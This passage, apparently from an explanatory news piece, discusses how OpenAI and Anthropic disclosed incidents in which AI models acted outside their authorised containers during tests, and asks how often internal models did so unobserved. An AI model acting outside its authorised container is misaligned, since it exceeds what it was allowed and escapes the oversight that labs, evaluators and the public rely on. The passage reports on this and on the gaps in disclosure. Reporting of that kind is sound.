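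It is also unclear whether Anthropic was the more open company that summer. OpenAI disclosed its incident first, and Anthropic might not have searched without that example. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, two weeks before Anthropic published a comparable one. Between the two reports, Casar complained that Anthropic had released no logs and had fully answered fewer than half of his questions. Anthropic later released the complete Mythos 5 transcript, so some of the delay may have been due to caution about the victims' security.

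Casar had asked how many times in the past year a model that Anthropic was using internally had acted outside its authorised container, and this was the most important of the unanswered questions. The known incidents all happened in tests, which somebody eventually reviewed. If AI systems are increasingly doing a lab's own research, the failures that matter most could happen in its everyday work, where the public learns about them only if the lab looks for them, tells an evaluator, and allows the evaluator to publish.
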